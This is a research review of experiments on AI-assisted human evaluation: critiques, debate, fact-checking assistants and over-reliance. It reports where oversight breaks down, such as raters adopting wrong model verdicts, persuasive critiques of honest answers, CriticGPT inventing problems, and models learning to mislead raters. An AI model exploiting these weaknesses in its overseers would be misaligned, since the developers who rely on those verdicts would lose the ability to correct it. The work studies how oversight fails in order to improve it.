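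Raters may not find critiques much easier to judge than answers, although the method assumes that they do. When raters compared two critiques for helpfulness, they agreed about 75% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. This was no higher than their agreement when comparing two answers. If one critique in each pair really is better and raters make mistakes independently, 75% agreement means each rater picks the better one about 85% of the time. Agreement does not directly test whether raters can recognise an invalid critique, since two people can agree that both critiques are valid and disagree about which matters more. Still, the result leaves the assumption with less support than the analogy of confirming a reported bug suggests.

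A test without human raters also shows that a persuasive critique is weak evidence of a bad answer. Saunders and colleagues gave their largest model pairs of answers, one honest and one misleading, and compared two ways of picking the honest one. In the first, the model estimated how likely each answer was to contain a flaw. In the second, it wrote several critiques of each answer and used the highest helpfulness score among them to measure how bad the answer was. The second method improved as the model wrote more critiques, but it never matched the direct estimate. One likely reason is that the model could often write a convincing critique of the honest answer too.

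### Invented problems in code reviews

The main evidence on invented flaws is about code. McAleese and colleagues compared reviews by contractors alone, by CriticGPT alone, and by the two together. Other contractors judged four reviews of the same program side by side without knowing where each came from. They scored whether each review missed any severe problem, whether it contained a nit-pick, and whether it contained a "fake problem", meaning one the program did not have.

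CriticGPT alone nit-picked and invented problems much more often than people did, but less often than ChatGPT. Teams of contractors and CriticGPT fell between people and CriticGPT alone. The teams covered the severe problems about as well as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer problems, presumably because the contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments.

One published CriticGPT review identifies both a serious flaw and a trivial one. The task was to write a function that opens files only inside a particular directory. The review correctly points out that the program checks only how the file's path begins, so a file in a directory with a similar name could pass the check. It also lists as a flaw that the program opens files only for reading, although the task didn't require anything more. It ends by telling the programmer to fix all the issues, as if they were equally serious.

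Longer reviews were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to contain a nit-pick or an invented problem. McAleese and colleagues used this to make the trade-off adjustable. For each program, their system generated 28 candidate reviews and chose one by adding a bonus for each comment to a prediction of how highly people would rate the review. A larger bonus produced longer reviews, which caught more bugs but also included more invented problems. In signal detection terms, changing the bonus is much like changing the critic's strictness.

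At the same level of thoroughness, teams of people and CriticGPT made fewer spurious claims than CriticGPT alone at any setting, which looks like a real gain in the ability to tell good complaints from bad ones. But testing whether CriticGPT helps people requires comparing the teams with people working alone, and the results of that comparison are mixed. With CriticGPT's help, people found more of the severe problems but also reported more problems that were trivial or false. Some of the gain in severe problems could come from greater strictness, as in the 2022 experiment.

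Nobody knows how many false complaints are worth accepting for each real bug. McAleese and colleagues say that the ideal test would be to collect separate training data at each balance between the two and compare the models trained on them, but that this would cost too much. They also warn that critics may remove some human biases and introduce new ones. If a critic always objects to the same harmless feature, a model trained on the resulting verdicts will learn to avoid that feature.

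The reviews were easier to judge when the program had a known bug. For part of the data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs and described what they had done, much as the people who wrote the misleading summaries had. They also checked that an earlier critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. Contractors who judged the reviews agreed much more about whether a review mentioned the inserted bug than about whether it contained a nit-pick or was comprehensive. They also often disagreed about which of two reviews was better overall, though less so when they had a description of an inserted bug. Planted errors therefore make judgements more reliable, but they may differ from the mistakes models make naturally. The inserted bugs were harder to spot and more severe than those raters had caught in ordinary ChatGPT answers.

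The work on "flawless" ChatGPT answers, most of which contained no code, had no such reference. The only evidence that a problem was real was the judgement of a person who had just read the critique. McAleese and colleagues found that checking the answers with the highest-scoring critiques first turned up more real problems and fewer invented ones. The study also shows that an answer one rater labelled "flawless" may still have problems, so an experiment on false alarms needs better evidence that its answers are sound.

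### Answers that experts have checked

Experts can provide that evidence. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains five collections of long answers in medicine, law, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language. Experts confirmed that some answers were correct, and most of the flawed ones come with a note that locates or describes the error. One collection has 191 correct and 191 flawed solutions to difficult science questions, and another has 95 of each for mathematics. Researchers can measure hits and false alarms by including both correct and flawed answers in the same test.

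The notes also let researchers check whether a judge rejects an answer for the right reason. Recchia and colleagues tested language models and some human experts on the collections, but did not test whether critiques help people. Some models that were good at telling correct answers from flawed ones were much worse at explaining the error. On medical questions chosen because they had misled models, a single clinician identified the recorded error in 34% of the flawed answers, while the best model did so in 80%. Models can therefore meet a minimum requirement for a useful critic, which is to identify errors that a qualified person overlooks.

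One set of programming tasks is especially close to the problem of invalid critiques. Each task contains an argument that correctly concludes whether a program works but gives faulty reasons, and the judge has to explain what is wrong with the argument. The experts' explanations matched the reference explanation only 26% of the time, and the best model's 40%. The match rates may be low partly because experts describe the same fault in different ways, but the result still suggests that people have trouble recognizing a bad critique when the answer it criticizes really is bad. The people who wrote the misleading summaries faced the same task when they judged which of the raters' other complaints were valid.

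Expert labels are not perfect either. To check how clearly errors could be located, Recchia and colleagues told OpenAI's o3 model which solutions were correct and which were flawed, then asked it to describe the first error in each flawed one. Its descriptions matched those of the solutions' authors about 79% of the time in science and 90% in mathematics. A language model judged whether the descriptions matched, which may have favoured certain ways of explaining an error. People or models wrote many of the flaws on purpose, so these flaws may differ from the errors of a model that has learned to mislead its raters.

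Still, the collections are large enough to distinguish more accurate raters from stricter ones. Suppose one assisted and one unassisted rater judged each of the 191 correct science solutions. If the judgements were independent, the difference between the two groups' false-alarm rates would have a standard error of about 5 points. In the illustration above, the stricter raters' false-alarm rate rose from 30% to 57%, an increase of more than five standard errors. The raters would need to know enough science to follow the solutions, or both groups would mostly be guessing.

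## Does assistance save raters time?

In a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues, critiques helped raters record more flaws per minute but did not clearly reduce their time per answer. Time per answer matters to a developer who pays for verdicts, because each answer needs only one verdict, however many flaws it has. Flaws per minute matters more to a developer who wants the flaws themselves, for example as training data for a critic.

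### Minutes per answer and minutes per flaw

Saunders and colleagues timed raters in the early trial that compared zero, four and eight critiques. The ranges show one standard error, and the last column is the average time divided by the average number of flaws recorded.

| Critiques shown | Minutes per answer | Minutes per flaw recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.27 ± 0.31 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 5.82 ± 0.27 | 5.5 |
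| 8 | 6.26 ± 0.27 | 4.8 |

Raters with four critiques were 27 seconds faster than raters with none, but the standard error of that difference is about 25 seconds, so it could easily be chance. Raters with eight critiques were no faster or slower than raters with none, though the trial was too small to rule out a difference of up to about 50 seconds either way.

Minutes per flaw fell by more than 40%, mostly because assisted raters recorded more flaws for the same amount of reading. In the main experiment, each additional flaw that a rater recorded went with about one more minute of work. If the same was true in the trial, unassisted raters spent about 0.7 minutes per answer recording flaws and 5.5 minutes on everything else, presumably mostly reading. If seeing eight critiques had changed only the number of flaws recorded, to 1.3 per answer, raters would have taken 5.5 + 1.3 = 6.8 minutes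 per answer, or 5.2 minutes per flaw, which is close to the observed 4.8.

Minutes per flaw also doesn't show whether raters checked critiques efficiently or not at all, because a rater can adopt a critique with a click and never look at the passage. Checking eight critiques for just 20 seconds each would have taken 2 minutes 40 seconds, over 40% of the raters' total time. Yet raters with critiques took no longer than raters without them. Either they spent much less time searching for flaws themselves, or they dealt with most of the critiques in a few seconds each.

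The effort of recording a judgement can change what people record. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 crowdworkers check emissions figures, supposedly extracted by AI, against tables from company reports. Those who had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure made fewer rejections than those who didn't have to. In the 2022 experiments, by contrast, assistance made criticism easier to record, because adopting a critique took less work than writing one.

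The main experiment gave much the same result as the trial. Assisted raters took slightly longer per answer, but the difference disappeared when Saunders and colleagues accounted for how many flaws each rater recorded. They excluded times over an hour, which probably came from breaks or timer faults.

*AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024) found the same gap between the two measures. Professional translators marked the errors in short translated passages and then scored the passages. With assistance, a system based on GPT-4 had already marked likely errors, and the translators could keep, change or delete its marks. Time per passage fell only from 58 to 52 seconds, while the reported time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds. (Dividing the paper's averages gives an unassisted time per error nearer to two minutes.) The assisted translators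 submitted more than three times as many errors, most of which the system had marked.

### Open-ended work and deadlines

When raters can work as long as they like, as in the main 2022 experiment, the time they take depends on when they decide to stop. A rater who saves two minutes by using the list of critiques may use that time to look for more flaws, and so find more without finishing sooner. Another may assume the list is complete and stop early, which looks like a time saving even if the list missed something. OpenAI also paid its raters by the hour, so they had little reason to hurry.

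Under a strict deadline, raters cannot choose between finishing sooner and checking more thoroughly. If everyone works for exactly four minutes, help cannot save any time, so any benefit must appear in the flaws they find or the verdicts they give. Such a study measures how much raters can do in a fixed time. Measuring how they divide the benefit between speed and thoroughness requires an open-ended study.

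A study of court work falls between the two. When a defendant does not respond to a debt claim, a US court can rule for the creditor by default, but it should first check that the claim meets certain legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant that indicates whether each requirement is met and cites the relevant lines in the case file. They randomly assigned 66 law students to work with or without it. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to 10 minutes per case. The assisted students spent 12.8 seconds (25.9%) less on each requirement and were somewhat more accurate.

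These figures work out to about 49 seconds per requirement without help and 37 with it, or roughly 5.8 and 4.3 minutes for a case with seven requirements. On average, then, both groups finished well before the limit. Court attorneys in Los Angeles have about four minutes per case. Worledge and colleagues expect that a shorter limit might widen the gap in accuracy, because unassisted reviewers would not have time to be thorough, and narrow the gap in time. If both groups used all the time allowed, there would be no time saving to measure. The study's software also marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied, so under a tighter deadline, slower reviewers would have missed defects in the requirements they didn't finish.

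### Less searching

The law students saved the most time on requirements that would otherwise have meant searching the case files, which averaged about 55 pages. The assistant cut their time by 30–34% on four requirements that involved finding specific facts across several pages, such as the date of the last payment. It cut their time by 18% on tracing who had owned the debt, which takes more reasoning, and by 7% on a requirement they could check in one place, but neither of these reductions was statistically significant.

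In a side trial, Saunders and colleagues retrained the critic to support its critiques with quotations from the passage or the summary. When a rater clicked on a critique, the interface highlighted the quotations, and buttons scrolled the text to the right place. This saved raters a little under a minute. Simple string matching, which highlighted the longest strings of words that the critique and the text had in common, saved almost as much time, so most of the benefit came from taking raters to the right part of the text.

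Highlighting also saved time in a later study. *HoT* (2025) tested a method in which a language model marks the facts it has taken from its input. People judged whether answers were correct, 120 with highlights and 120 without. Highlights cut the time per answer by nearly 25%, from about 62 seconds to about 47.

Saunders and colleagues also found that critiques made raters faster at choosing between two answers, in a trial they abandoned. They don't say how much faster, and any gain in accuracy from the model's critiques was too small to distinguish from noise. A rater choosing between two answers may be able to stop after finding one serious flaw, while a rater who has to list every flaw must keep looking.

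The main task may also have been too easy for assistance to save much time. Saunders and colleagues say they saw little speed-up because the task took raters at most about ten minutes. They expected assistance to be most valuable on tasks that are hard for people to evaluate.

### A predicted saving that did not appear

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* tested a prediction, made beforehand, that suggestions from a language model would make people faster, and found no such effect. The task was to label quotes from recorded community conversations by theme. One set of quotes came from discussions of the pandemic in New York and had 20 possible labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism" of vaccines. The other came from Boston and had 41. Five crowdworkers labelled each of 200 quotes from each set. Most workers labelled 20 quotes, all in a single condition.

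Some workers saw no suggestions. Others saw GPT-4's suggested labels as a line of text below the quote, with or without a note that they came from AI. Another group saw the suggested labels already highlighted in the form. The researchers also repeated the text version with suggestions from Llama, an openly available model, and with the Boston quotes.

| Quotes | Suggestions | Seconds per quote | Seconds above the unassisted group |
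|---|---|---|---|
| New York | None | 54.3 | – |
| New York | GPT-4, highlighted | 66.2 | 11.9 |
| New York | GPT-4, text | 78.0 | 23.7 |
| New York | GPT-4, text with AI note | 78.8 | 24.5 |
| New York | Llama, text | 91.1 | 36.8 |
| Boston | None | 72.2 | – |
| Boston | GPT-4, text | 84.4 | 12.2 |

Every assisted group was slower than the unassisted one. But for each quote, the assisted workers also had to rate the suggestions as helpful and accurate overall, somewhat or not at all. The timings include this rating, and the researchers say it may account for the extra time.

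The last column shows how long the extra question would need to have taken for the suggestions to have saved any time. With highlighted labels, it would need to have taken more than 12 seconds, which is possible if people went back over the suggestions before rating them. With text suggestions for the New York quotes, it would need to have taken at least 24 seconds, which seems unlikely for a choice between three options. The study therefore gives no evidence of a saving, but it does not establish how much time the suggestions themselves added. Timing the extra question separately, or asking it at the end of the session, would have settled this.

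The workers were slower even though they adopted many of the suggestions. One reason may be that the suggestions saved them little searching. The quotes averaged 592 characters, about the length of a short paragraph, so workers could read one in well under a minute. They still had to consider each group of labels, and the suggestions gave them more to read. The researchers also note that workers might have approved suggestions faster under a different pay structure.

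### Time to a correct verdict

Faster rating is only useful if the verdicts are right, so a better measure is the time it takes to reach a correct verdict. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, came close to measuring this. They asked 162 people to check details that an AI had supposedly extracted from science news articles, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another saw only the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw only a language model's explanation of the answer. The researchers timed only correct judgements, which took an average of 45.8 seconds with the full article, 33.0 with the paragraphs and 25.4 with the explanation.

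The explanations look best by this measure, but the measure favours people who accept everything. Someone who approved every answer after two seconds would be right 70% of the time, and those correct judgements would all be very fast. The group with explanations did tend to accept answers, approving 86.5% of them.

It helps to look at the wrong answers separately. The study's averages allow an estimate of how many of them each group caught:

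share caught = ½ × [1 + (accuracy − acceptance) / 0.3]

Here accuracy is the share of all judgements that were correct, acceptance is the share of answers that people approved, and 0.3 is the share of answers that were wrong. If people spent the average time on every answer, the time per wrong answer caught is that time divided by the share caught.

| Help | Seconds per correct judgement | Wrong answers caught | Seconds per wrong answer caught |
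|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 74% | 62 |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 81% | 41 |
| Explanation | 25.4 | 40% | 63 |

On this rough estimate, the explanations lose their advantage over the full article, while the paragraphs keep theirs. An experiment on critiques should likewise report the time per correct verdict separately for flawed and sound answers. A rater who approves everything would then show little time per correct verdict on the sound answers but no correct verdicts on the flawed ones.

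Studies also need to measure the time people spend checking the model's help separately, because total time is a poor guide to whether anyone checked. In the emissions study, Beck and colleagues found that people spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 on right ones. They also spent the same time whether their own judgement was right or wrong. After the researchers adjusted for other differences between people, those who took longer over the whole task missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct figures.

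One way to separate the two is to have raters read the text and the answer first, then show them the critiques one at a time and time each decision to accept or reject. The experimenter could then see whether raters take longer over invalid critiques than valid ones, and whether they return to the text before deciding. However, raters who have already read the text can't save time by going straight to the right passage. An alternative is to log clicks and scrolling in an interface like the one from the quotation trial, where raters clicked on a critique to see its supporting text. The log could show when raters were checking a critique, and collecting it wouldn't change the order in which they worked.

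## Do assisted raters reach more accurate verdicts?

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues tried to measure whether model-written critiques make raters' verdicts more accurate, and found no clear gain. In a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, quotations from the web improved raters' verdicts, but adding the model's own conclusions mostly didn't help. The quotations also stopped helping once raters had more practice.

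### From flaws to verdicts

Saunders and colleagues argue that assisted raters give better labels, and that better labels make a better training signal. By labels they mean judgements of whether an answer contains any flaw, so a rater improves the data by finding a real flaw in an answer that would otherwise have passed. But most long answers have some flaw, so developers usually want to know how bad an answer is, or which of two answers is better. Finding more flaws may not change those judgements.

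One question in the 2022 experiment was what a text says about asynchronous programming, which lets a program do other tasks while it waits. The misleading answer was blank, which wrongly implied that the text did not cover the topic.

| Answer | Rater without critiques | Rater with critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | No flaws. Score 7 | One flaw. Score 5 |
| Misleading | One flaw. Score 1 | Two flaws. Score 1 |
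| Model | No flaws. Score 7 | Three flaws. Score 5 |

The assisted raters recorded six flaws and the unassisted raters recorded one, but both groups ranked the answers the same way, with the honest and model answers tied and the blank answer far below. A reward model trained on choices between answers would therefore learn no more from the assisted raters than from the unassisted ones.

On another question, about the disappearance of a man called Mike, the order changed. Unassisted raters gave the honest answer 7 and the model's answer 4. Assisted raters gave them 5 and 6, partly because one of them used a critique that correctly pointed out that Mike worked at a golf course, not a "court". That error hardly matters in a summary of how Mike died. Each score also came from a different person, so the change may have nothing to do with the critiques. The experimenter needs a reference verdict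 to tell which order is right, because counting flaws cannot show this.

### The comparison trial

Saunders and colleagues first had single raters choose between two answers, using the choice of five unassisted raters as ground truth. Single raters who saw critiques written by people matched the group significantly more often. With model-written critiques, the improvement was small and within noise. The researchers abandoned the trial because it needed much more labelling than asking raters to point out flaws, and they did not publish the size of either gain.

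A rough calculation shows why it needed so much. If raters make mistakes independently and each picks the better answer about 85% of the time, as their rate of agreement suggests, a majority of five is right about 97% of the time. Suppose critiques raise one rater's accuracy from 85% to 90%. That rater's agreement with the majority then rises from about 83% to 88%, a difference that reaches two standard errors only after about 440 comparisons. Each comparison needs seven judgements: five for the ground truth, one with critiques and one without. That makes about 3,100 judgements in total, each of which requires reading a passage.

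The design has a deeper problem if raters tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a misleading answer fools four of the five unassisted raters, but a critique helps the assisted rater judge it correctly. The assisted rater's verdict still counts as wrong because it disagrees with the majority. Comparison with the unassisted group can therefore show whether help makes one person as reliable as the group, but not whether it corrects errors that most of the group would make.

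Errors that most raters share also matter more for training because, as Saunders and colleagues note, a large enough dataset averages out occasional carelessness but not errors that mislead people in a consistent direction. Their trial could detect whether critiques helped raters avoid careless errors, but a developer can also reduce the effect of those errors by paying for more raters.

The gain from human-written critiques still suggests that good enough critiques can help raters choose between two answers. Raters found people's critiques helpful much more often than the model's, so the 2022 model's critiques may not have been good enough. A new trial could test a current model's critiques on the released pairs of honest and misleading answers. The better answer in each pair is already known, so the trial would not need a group of five to decide.

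### Arguments for both sides

Two experiments in 2022 found that raters did not choose better between two answers when they saw an argument for each. People wrote the arguments in both experiments, so the quality of a model's writing does not explain the result.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired experienced writers to read long passages, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, one writer argued for the correct answer and another for a wrong answer that the researchers had picked and readers found tempting. Both supported their arguments with up to three short quotations. Then 194 crowdworkers chose between the two answers, with 90 seconds to consult the passage. Some had only the passage, some also had the quotations, and some had the passage, the quotations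 and the arguments.

The workers did worst with the passage alone and best with the quotations but no arguments. The median time fell from 69 seconds with the passage alone to 54 with quotations, or 57 with both quotations and arguments. Workers who said in a survey afterwards that they had read the quotations were more accurate than those who said they had not. Whether they had read the arguments made no significant difference.

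Debaters normally answer each other, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a counter-argument to each argument. They kept the better half of a group of 32 judges, gave them five minutes per judgement and let them abstain. At first the pay made it worthwhile to answer when at least 60% sure, and later only when at least 75% sure. These are the verdicts after both rounds of argument:

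| When answering paid off | What judges saw with the passage | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 60% sure | Quotations | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| At least 60% sure | Quotations and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| At least 75% sure | Quotations | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| At least 75% sure | Quotations and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The arguments had no significant effect on accuracy. Under the looser pay scheme, judges who read them were wrong slightly more often, and confidently wrong more often. Under the stricter scheme, judges gave about five correct answers for every wrong one, whether or not they read the arguments.

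One of the published questions shows why arguments may add so little. It asks for the main concern of an alien ship carrying off a group of humans. Both answers are to deliver them unharmed, either to the ship's masters, which is correct, or to bounty hunters, which is wrong. Both writers quote the same line, in which the machine says its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. One writer argues that wanting captives unharmed is typical of bounty hunters. The other replies that the story never mentions bounty hunters, which would be a strong objection if true. But no quotation can prove that something is missing from a story, so the judge has to search the text or trust the writer.

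These results do not transfer directly to critiques. By design, half the arguments defended a wrong answer, whereas a good critic should be right more than half the time. The judges could also search the passage themselves. Jain and colleagues interpret the wider research on debate as showing that it helps mainly when the debaters know something the judge does not.

### When the model is the better rater

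The Google DeepMind study by Jain and colleagues used 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, Google's AI model, had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority vote served as ground truth. The researchers recruited the experiment's raters through Prolific, a site for online studies, and did not select them for skill at fact-checking.

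The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had fine-tuned for the task. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out relevant quotations, explained what they implied about each claim and then labelled the whole sentence. Its labels were right 87.7% of the time. Single unassisted raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote of several raters 80.6%. (The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the same majority vote, without explaining the difference.)

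With an assistant this accurate, a gain in raters' accuracy doesn't necessarily mean they judged better, because a rater could have gained more than 12 points by copying every label. It is harder to tell whether raters add anything to the model, and to study this the researchers first had to find sentences on which people did better than the model.

The researchers used the model's confidence to decide which sentences to leave to human raters. They ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common label. The confidence score was the share of the remaining runs that gave that label. If 20 of 33 remaining runs labelled a sentence accurate, the confidence was about 61%. When confidence was above 62%, the researchers accepted the model's label. Otherwise they used the majority vote of the human raters. The human vote decided 280 sentences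 and was right on 71.3% of them, compared with 60.5% for the model. Accuracy over all 1,918 sentences rose to 89.3%.

The gain from routing is the share of sentences that go to people, multiplied by how much better people do on them:

280/1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 points

If raters had judged all 280 sentences perfectly, overall accuracy would have been about 93.5% by the same formula, which is the most any form of help could achieve with this threshold. The limit isn't higher because about 125 of the model's roughly 236 errors were on sentences it was confident about, which no person would have checked. The 89.3% is probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result.

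### What to show raters

Next, Jain and colleagues tested whether help from the assistant would improve people's verdicts on the sentences where the model was unsure. This was a difficult test because the assistant's labels were worse than the raters' on these sentences. One group worked unassisted, and nine groups saw different parts of the assistant's output. The groups averaged 72 people, and nobody was in more than one.

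The group with the simplest form of help saw a list of search results. A second group also saw quotations the assistant had selected from web pages as evidence. Six groups saw various combinations of this evidence with the assistant's reasoning, verdict and confidence score. The last group saw two write-ups with opposite verdicts. Raters saw warnings that the assistant could be wrong.

The table shows the average accuracy of individual raters on the 280 unsure sentences, for the forms of help with the clearest results.

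| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Model's verdict right | Model's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Everything except confidence | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Everything | No clear change | 84% | Worse |
| Verdict and confidence | No clear change | Better | Worse |
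| Opposing write-ups | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The 45% is an estimate based on the other figures in its row and the model's 60.5% accuracy on these sentences. The other three forms were the verdict alone and two combinations without the verdict. All three helped raters when the model was right. When it was wrong, raters did slightly, but not significantly, worse than with no help.

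Only the search results with evidence clearly improved accuracy overall. When the assistant drew the wrong conclusion from useful quotations, raters who saw only the quotations could still draw the right one, but raters who also saw its reasoning and verdict tended to accept its mistake. The latter group's accuracy rose about 15 points when the assistant was right and fell about 16 when it was wrong, for only a slight overall gain. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about the project given before its results were out, Bridgers (2024) warned that an overall gain from assistance can hide this kind of harm.

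The best form of help therefore depends on how often the model is right. If the table's figures held for other sentences, raters would do better with everything except confidence than with evidence alone once the model's verdicts were right more than about 74% of the time:

86*a* + 45(1 − *a*) > 79.3*a* + 64(1 − *a*), which gives *a* > 0.74

Here *a* is the share of sentences on which the model is right. If *a* is 90%, raters with the longer output would be right about 82% of the time and raters with evidence about 78%. Raters would do best with the model's conclusions on sentences where the model is most accurate, but a developer has the least need of raters there because it could use the model's own labels, which would be right 90% of the time.

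The advantage of evidence is less certain than the table may suggest. By chance alone, a single form of help would differ from no help by as much as evidence did about 2% of the time. With nine forms, the chance that at least one would differ that much is nearly one in five, if the comparisons are treated as independent. In direct comparisons, evidence was significantly better than the opposing write-ups and the verdict with confidence, but not significantly better than the other forms. The last column also does not show what happens when the quotations themselves are misleading, because the researchers sorted sentences by whether the model's final verdict was right.

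Other studies had similar results. Quotations helped the readers in the one-turn debate experiment. In Irons and colleagues' study of science news, people who saw relevant paragraphs caught about twice as many wrong answers as people who saw an explanation.

Raters given the opposing write-ups were the least accurate, though not significantly less accurate than unassisted raters. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored the write-ups, which contained twice as much text as the next longest form of help. The model also had not been trained to argue for both sides. Every form of help made raters slower, and the plain search results slowed them most, so the gain in accuracy from evidence required extra time.

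### Raters with more practice

The study's highest accuracy, 91.3%, came from routing the unsure sentences to people with search results and evidence. Jain and colleagues reran that condition with 264 raters, and let people from earlier experiments take part, to get enough votes for a majority on each sentence. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the unsure sentences. Overall accuracy was significantly higher than the 89.3% from routing to unassisted raters, but those unassisted raters had worked in the first wave, when the pool had less practice.

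The third wave allows a fairer comparison, because the researchers ran assisted and unassisted groups at the same time.

| Who judged the unsure sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| The model | 87.7% |
| Unassisted raters, first wave | 89.3% |
| Raters with evidence, repeat run | 91.3% |
| Unassisted raters, third wave | 90.3% |
| Raters with evidence, third wave | 90.5% |
| Raters with everything except confidence, third wave | 89.3% |
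| Raters with everything, third wave | 88.9% |

In the third wave, evidence added 0.2 percentage points, or about four sentences. The difference was also small for single raters, who on the unsure sentences were right 75.1% of the time with evidence in the repeat run and 74.1% of the time without it in the third wave. Much of the apparent gain from 89.3% to 91.3% may therefore have come from practice, a possibility that Jain and colleagues also raise. It is hard to say how much, because the third-wave raters probably had the most practice and each run collected a different number of votes per sentence.

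Practice also made the full output harmful. Third-wave raters who saw everything, including the confidence score, were right on 70.0% of the unsure sentences, significantly below the 74.1% for unassisted raters. In the second wave, the same help had made no clear difference overall. One likely reason is that better raters lose more accuracy when they follow the model. Someone who copied its verdict on every unsure sentence would be right 60.5% of the time, about 7 points below an unassisted rater in the second wave and nearly 14 points below one in the third.

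Paying for accuracy had a similar but weaker effect. In a side experiment, raters received double their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their verdicts right. On sentences that the model got wrong, the bonus raised unassisted accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1%, a barely significant difference. Evidence still seemed to add 3.5 points for raters offered the bonus, but that gain was no longer significant. Raters who saw the model's reasoning and verdict followed its mistakes even when offered the bonus.

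The results above cover only sentences on which the model was unsure. Across all 1,918 sentences, assisted raters were more accurate than unassisted raters even in the third wave, but less accurate than the model alone. Without routing, the study would have shown that assistance improved verdicts, and a developer could have missed that the model's own labels were even more accurate.

### From one sentence to a long answer

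The fact-checking task doesn't require raters to weigh flaws against each other, which is what makes verdicts on long answers difficult. A sentence is inaccurate if any claim in it is false, so finding one false claim is enough to reach a verdict. A rater who finds three flaws in one long answer and one in another still has to decide whether the three matter more than the one. Help could make raters better at checking sentences without making them better at weighing flaws.

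The assistant also differed from a critic in that it looked for support as well as contradictions, and it often concluded that a sentence was accurate. A critique is closer to a verdict than to evidence, so the results give reason to expect that raters will sometimes follow a mistaken critique, but they do not show how often. The results also suggest a form of critique that the study did not test, which would quote the part of the source that conflicts with the answer and let the rater decide whether the conflict is real. A rater could check a changed name this way, but would have to know the whole source to judge whether a summary left out something important.

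Fact-checkers and raters of summaries also need different kinds of search. In fact-checking, the evidence could be anywhere on the web, so an assistant that finds the right page has completed much of the task. Someone who rates a summary already has the source, so quotations from it may help less when it is short and more when it is a book. Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, also note that Jain and colleagues studied a single domain and type of task.

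## What happens when the model's help or answer is wrong?

When a model's help is wrong, people often follow it, and they can end up less accurate than people who had no help. Two biases contribute to this over-reliance. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, notice and believe whatever supports a view one already holds. A rater can accept the model's answer because of automation bias and then, because of confirmation bias, look mainly for evidence that supports it. The opposite mistake, rejecting help that is right, is called under-reliance.

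### Accuracy on the model's mistakes

Overall accuracy can hide over-reliance, so Shi and colleagues split it into two probabilities:

- *q*₀ = Pr(human right | model wrong)
- *q*₁ = Pr(human right | model right)

A person's overall accuracy is *a* × *q*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *q*₀, where *a* is the share of questions the model gets right, *q*₁ is the person's accuracy on those questions, and *q*₀ is their accuracy on the rest. For example, if a model got 70 of 100 questions right, *a* would be 0.7. Help that raises *q*₁ and lowers *q*₀ can therefore leave overall accuracy unchanged.

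| Person's correct answers | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| On the 70 questions the model got right | 49 (*q*₁ = 70%) | 56 (*q*₁ = 80%) |
| On the 30 questions the model got wrong | 15 (*q*₀ = 50%) | 8 (*q*₀ = 27%) |
| All 100 questions | 64 | 64 |

The help reduces how many of the model's mistakes the person can correct, even though the last row shows no difference. A developer already has the model's 70 right answers, so the person is most useful on the other 30. Without help, the person could correct 15 of those, so a perfect combination of the two would get 85 right. With help, the most they could get right together is 78.

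Questions a model gets wrong tend to be hard for people too, so a low *q*₀ does not prove over-reliance. In Shi and colleagues' data, unassisted people were right on about 37% of the items the model got wrong and about 76% of those it got right. Over-reliance shows up as a lower *q*₀ than unassisted people get on the same items. A stronger design also asks each person for a verdict before the help appears, so the experimenter can count how often wrong help leads someone to abandon a right answer.

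### Convincing explanations

Si, Goyal and colleagues found this pattern in an early fact-checking experiment with language models, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023). They had 80 crowdworkers each judge 20 claims, half of them true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to fool readers. Each crowdworker was in one of five groups. One group saw only the claims. Three other groups also saw, for each claim, ten Wikipedia paragraphs, a short ChatGPT explanation that included its verdict, or both. The fifth group saw two ChatGPT explanations for each claim, one arguing that it was true and the other that it was false.

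The single explanation was the best form of help overall, but the results were different on the 22% of claims where ChatGPT's verdict was wrong. Across all claims, the explanation raised accuracy from 59% to 74%, about as much as the Wikipedia paragraphs did (73%). People took one minute per claim with the explanation, compared with two and a half with the paragraphs.

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
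|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
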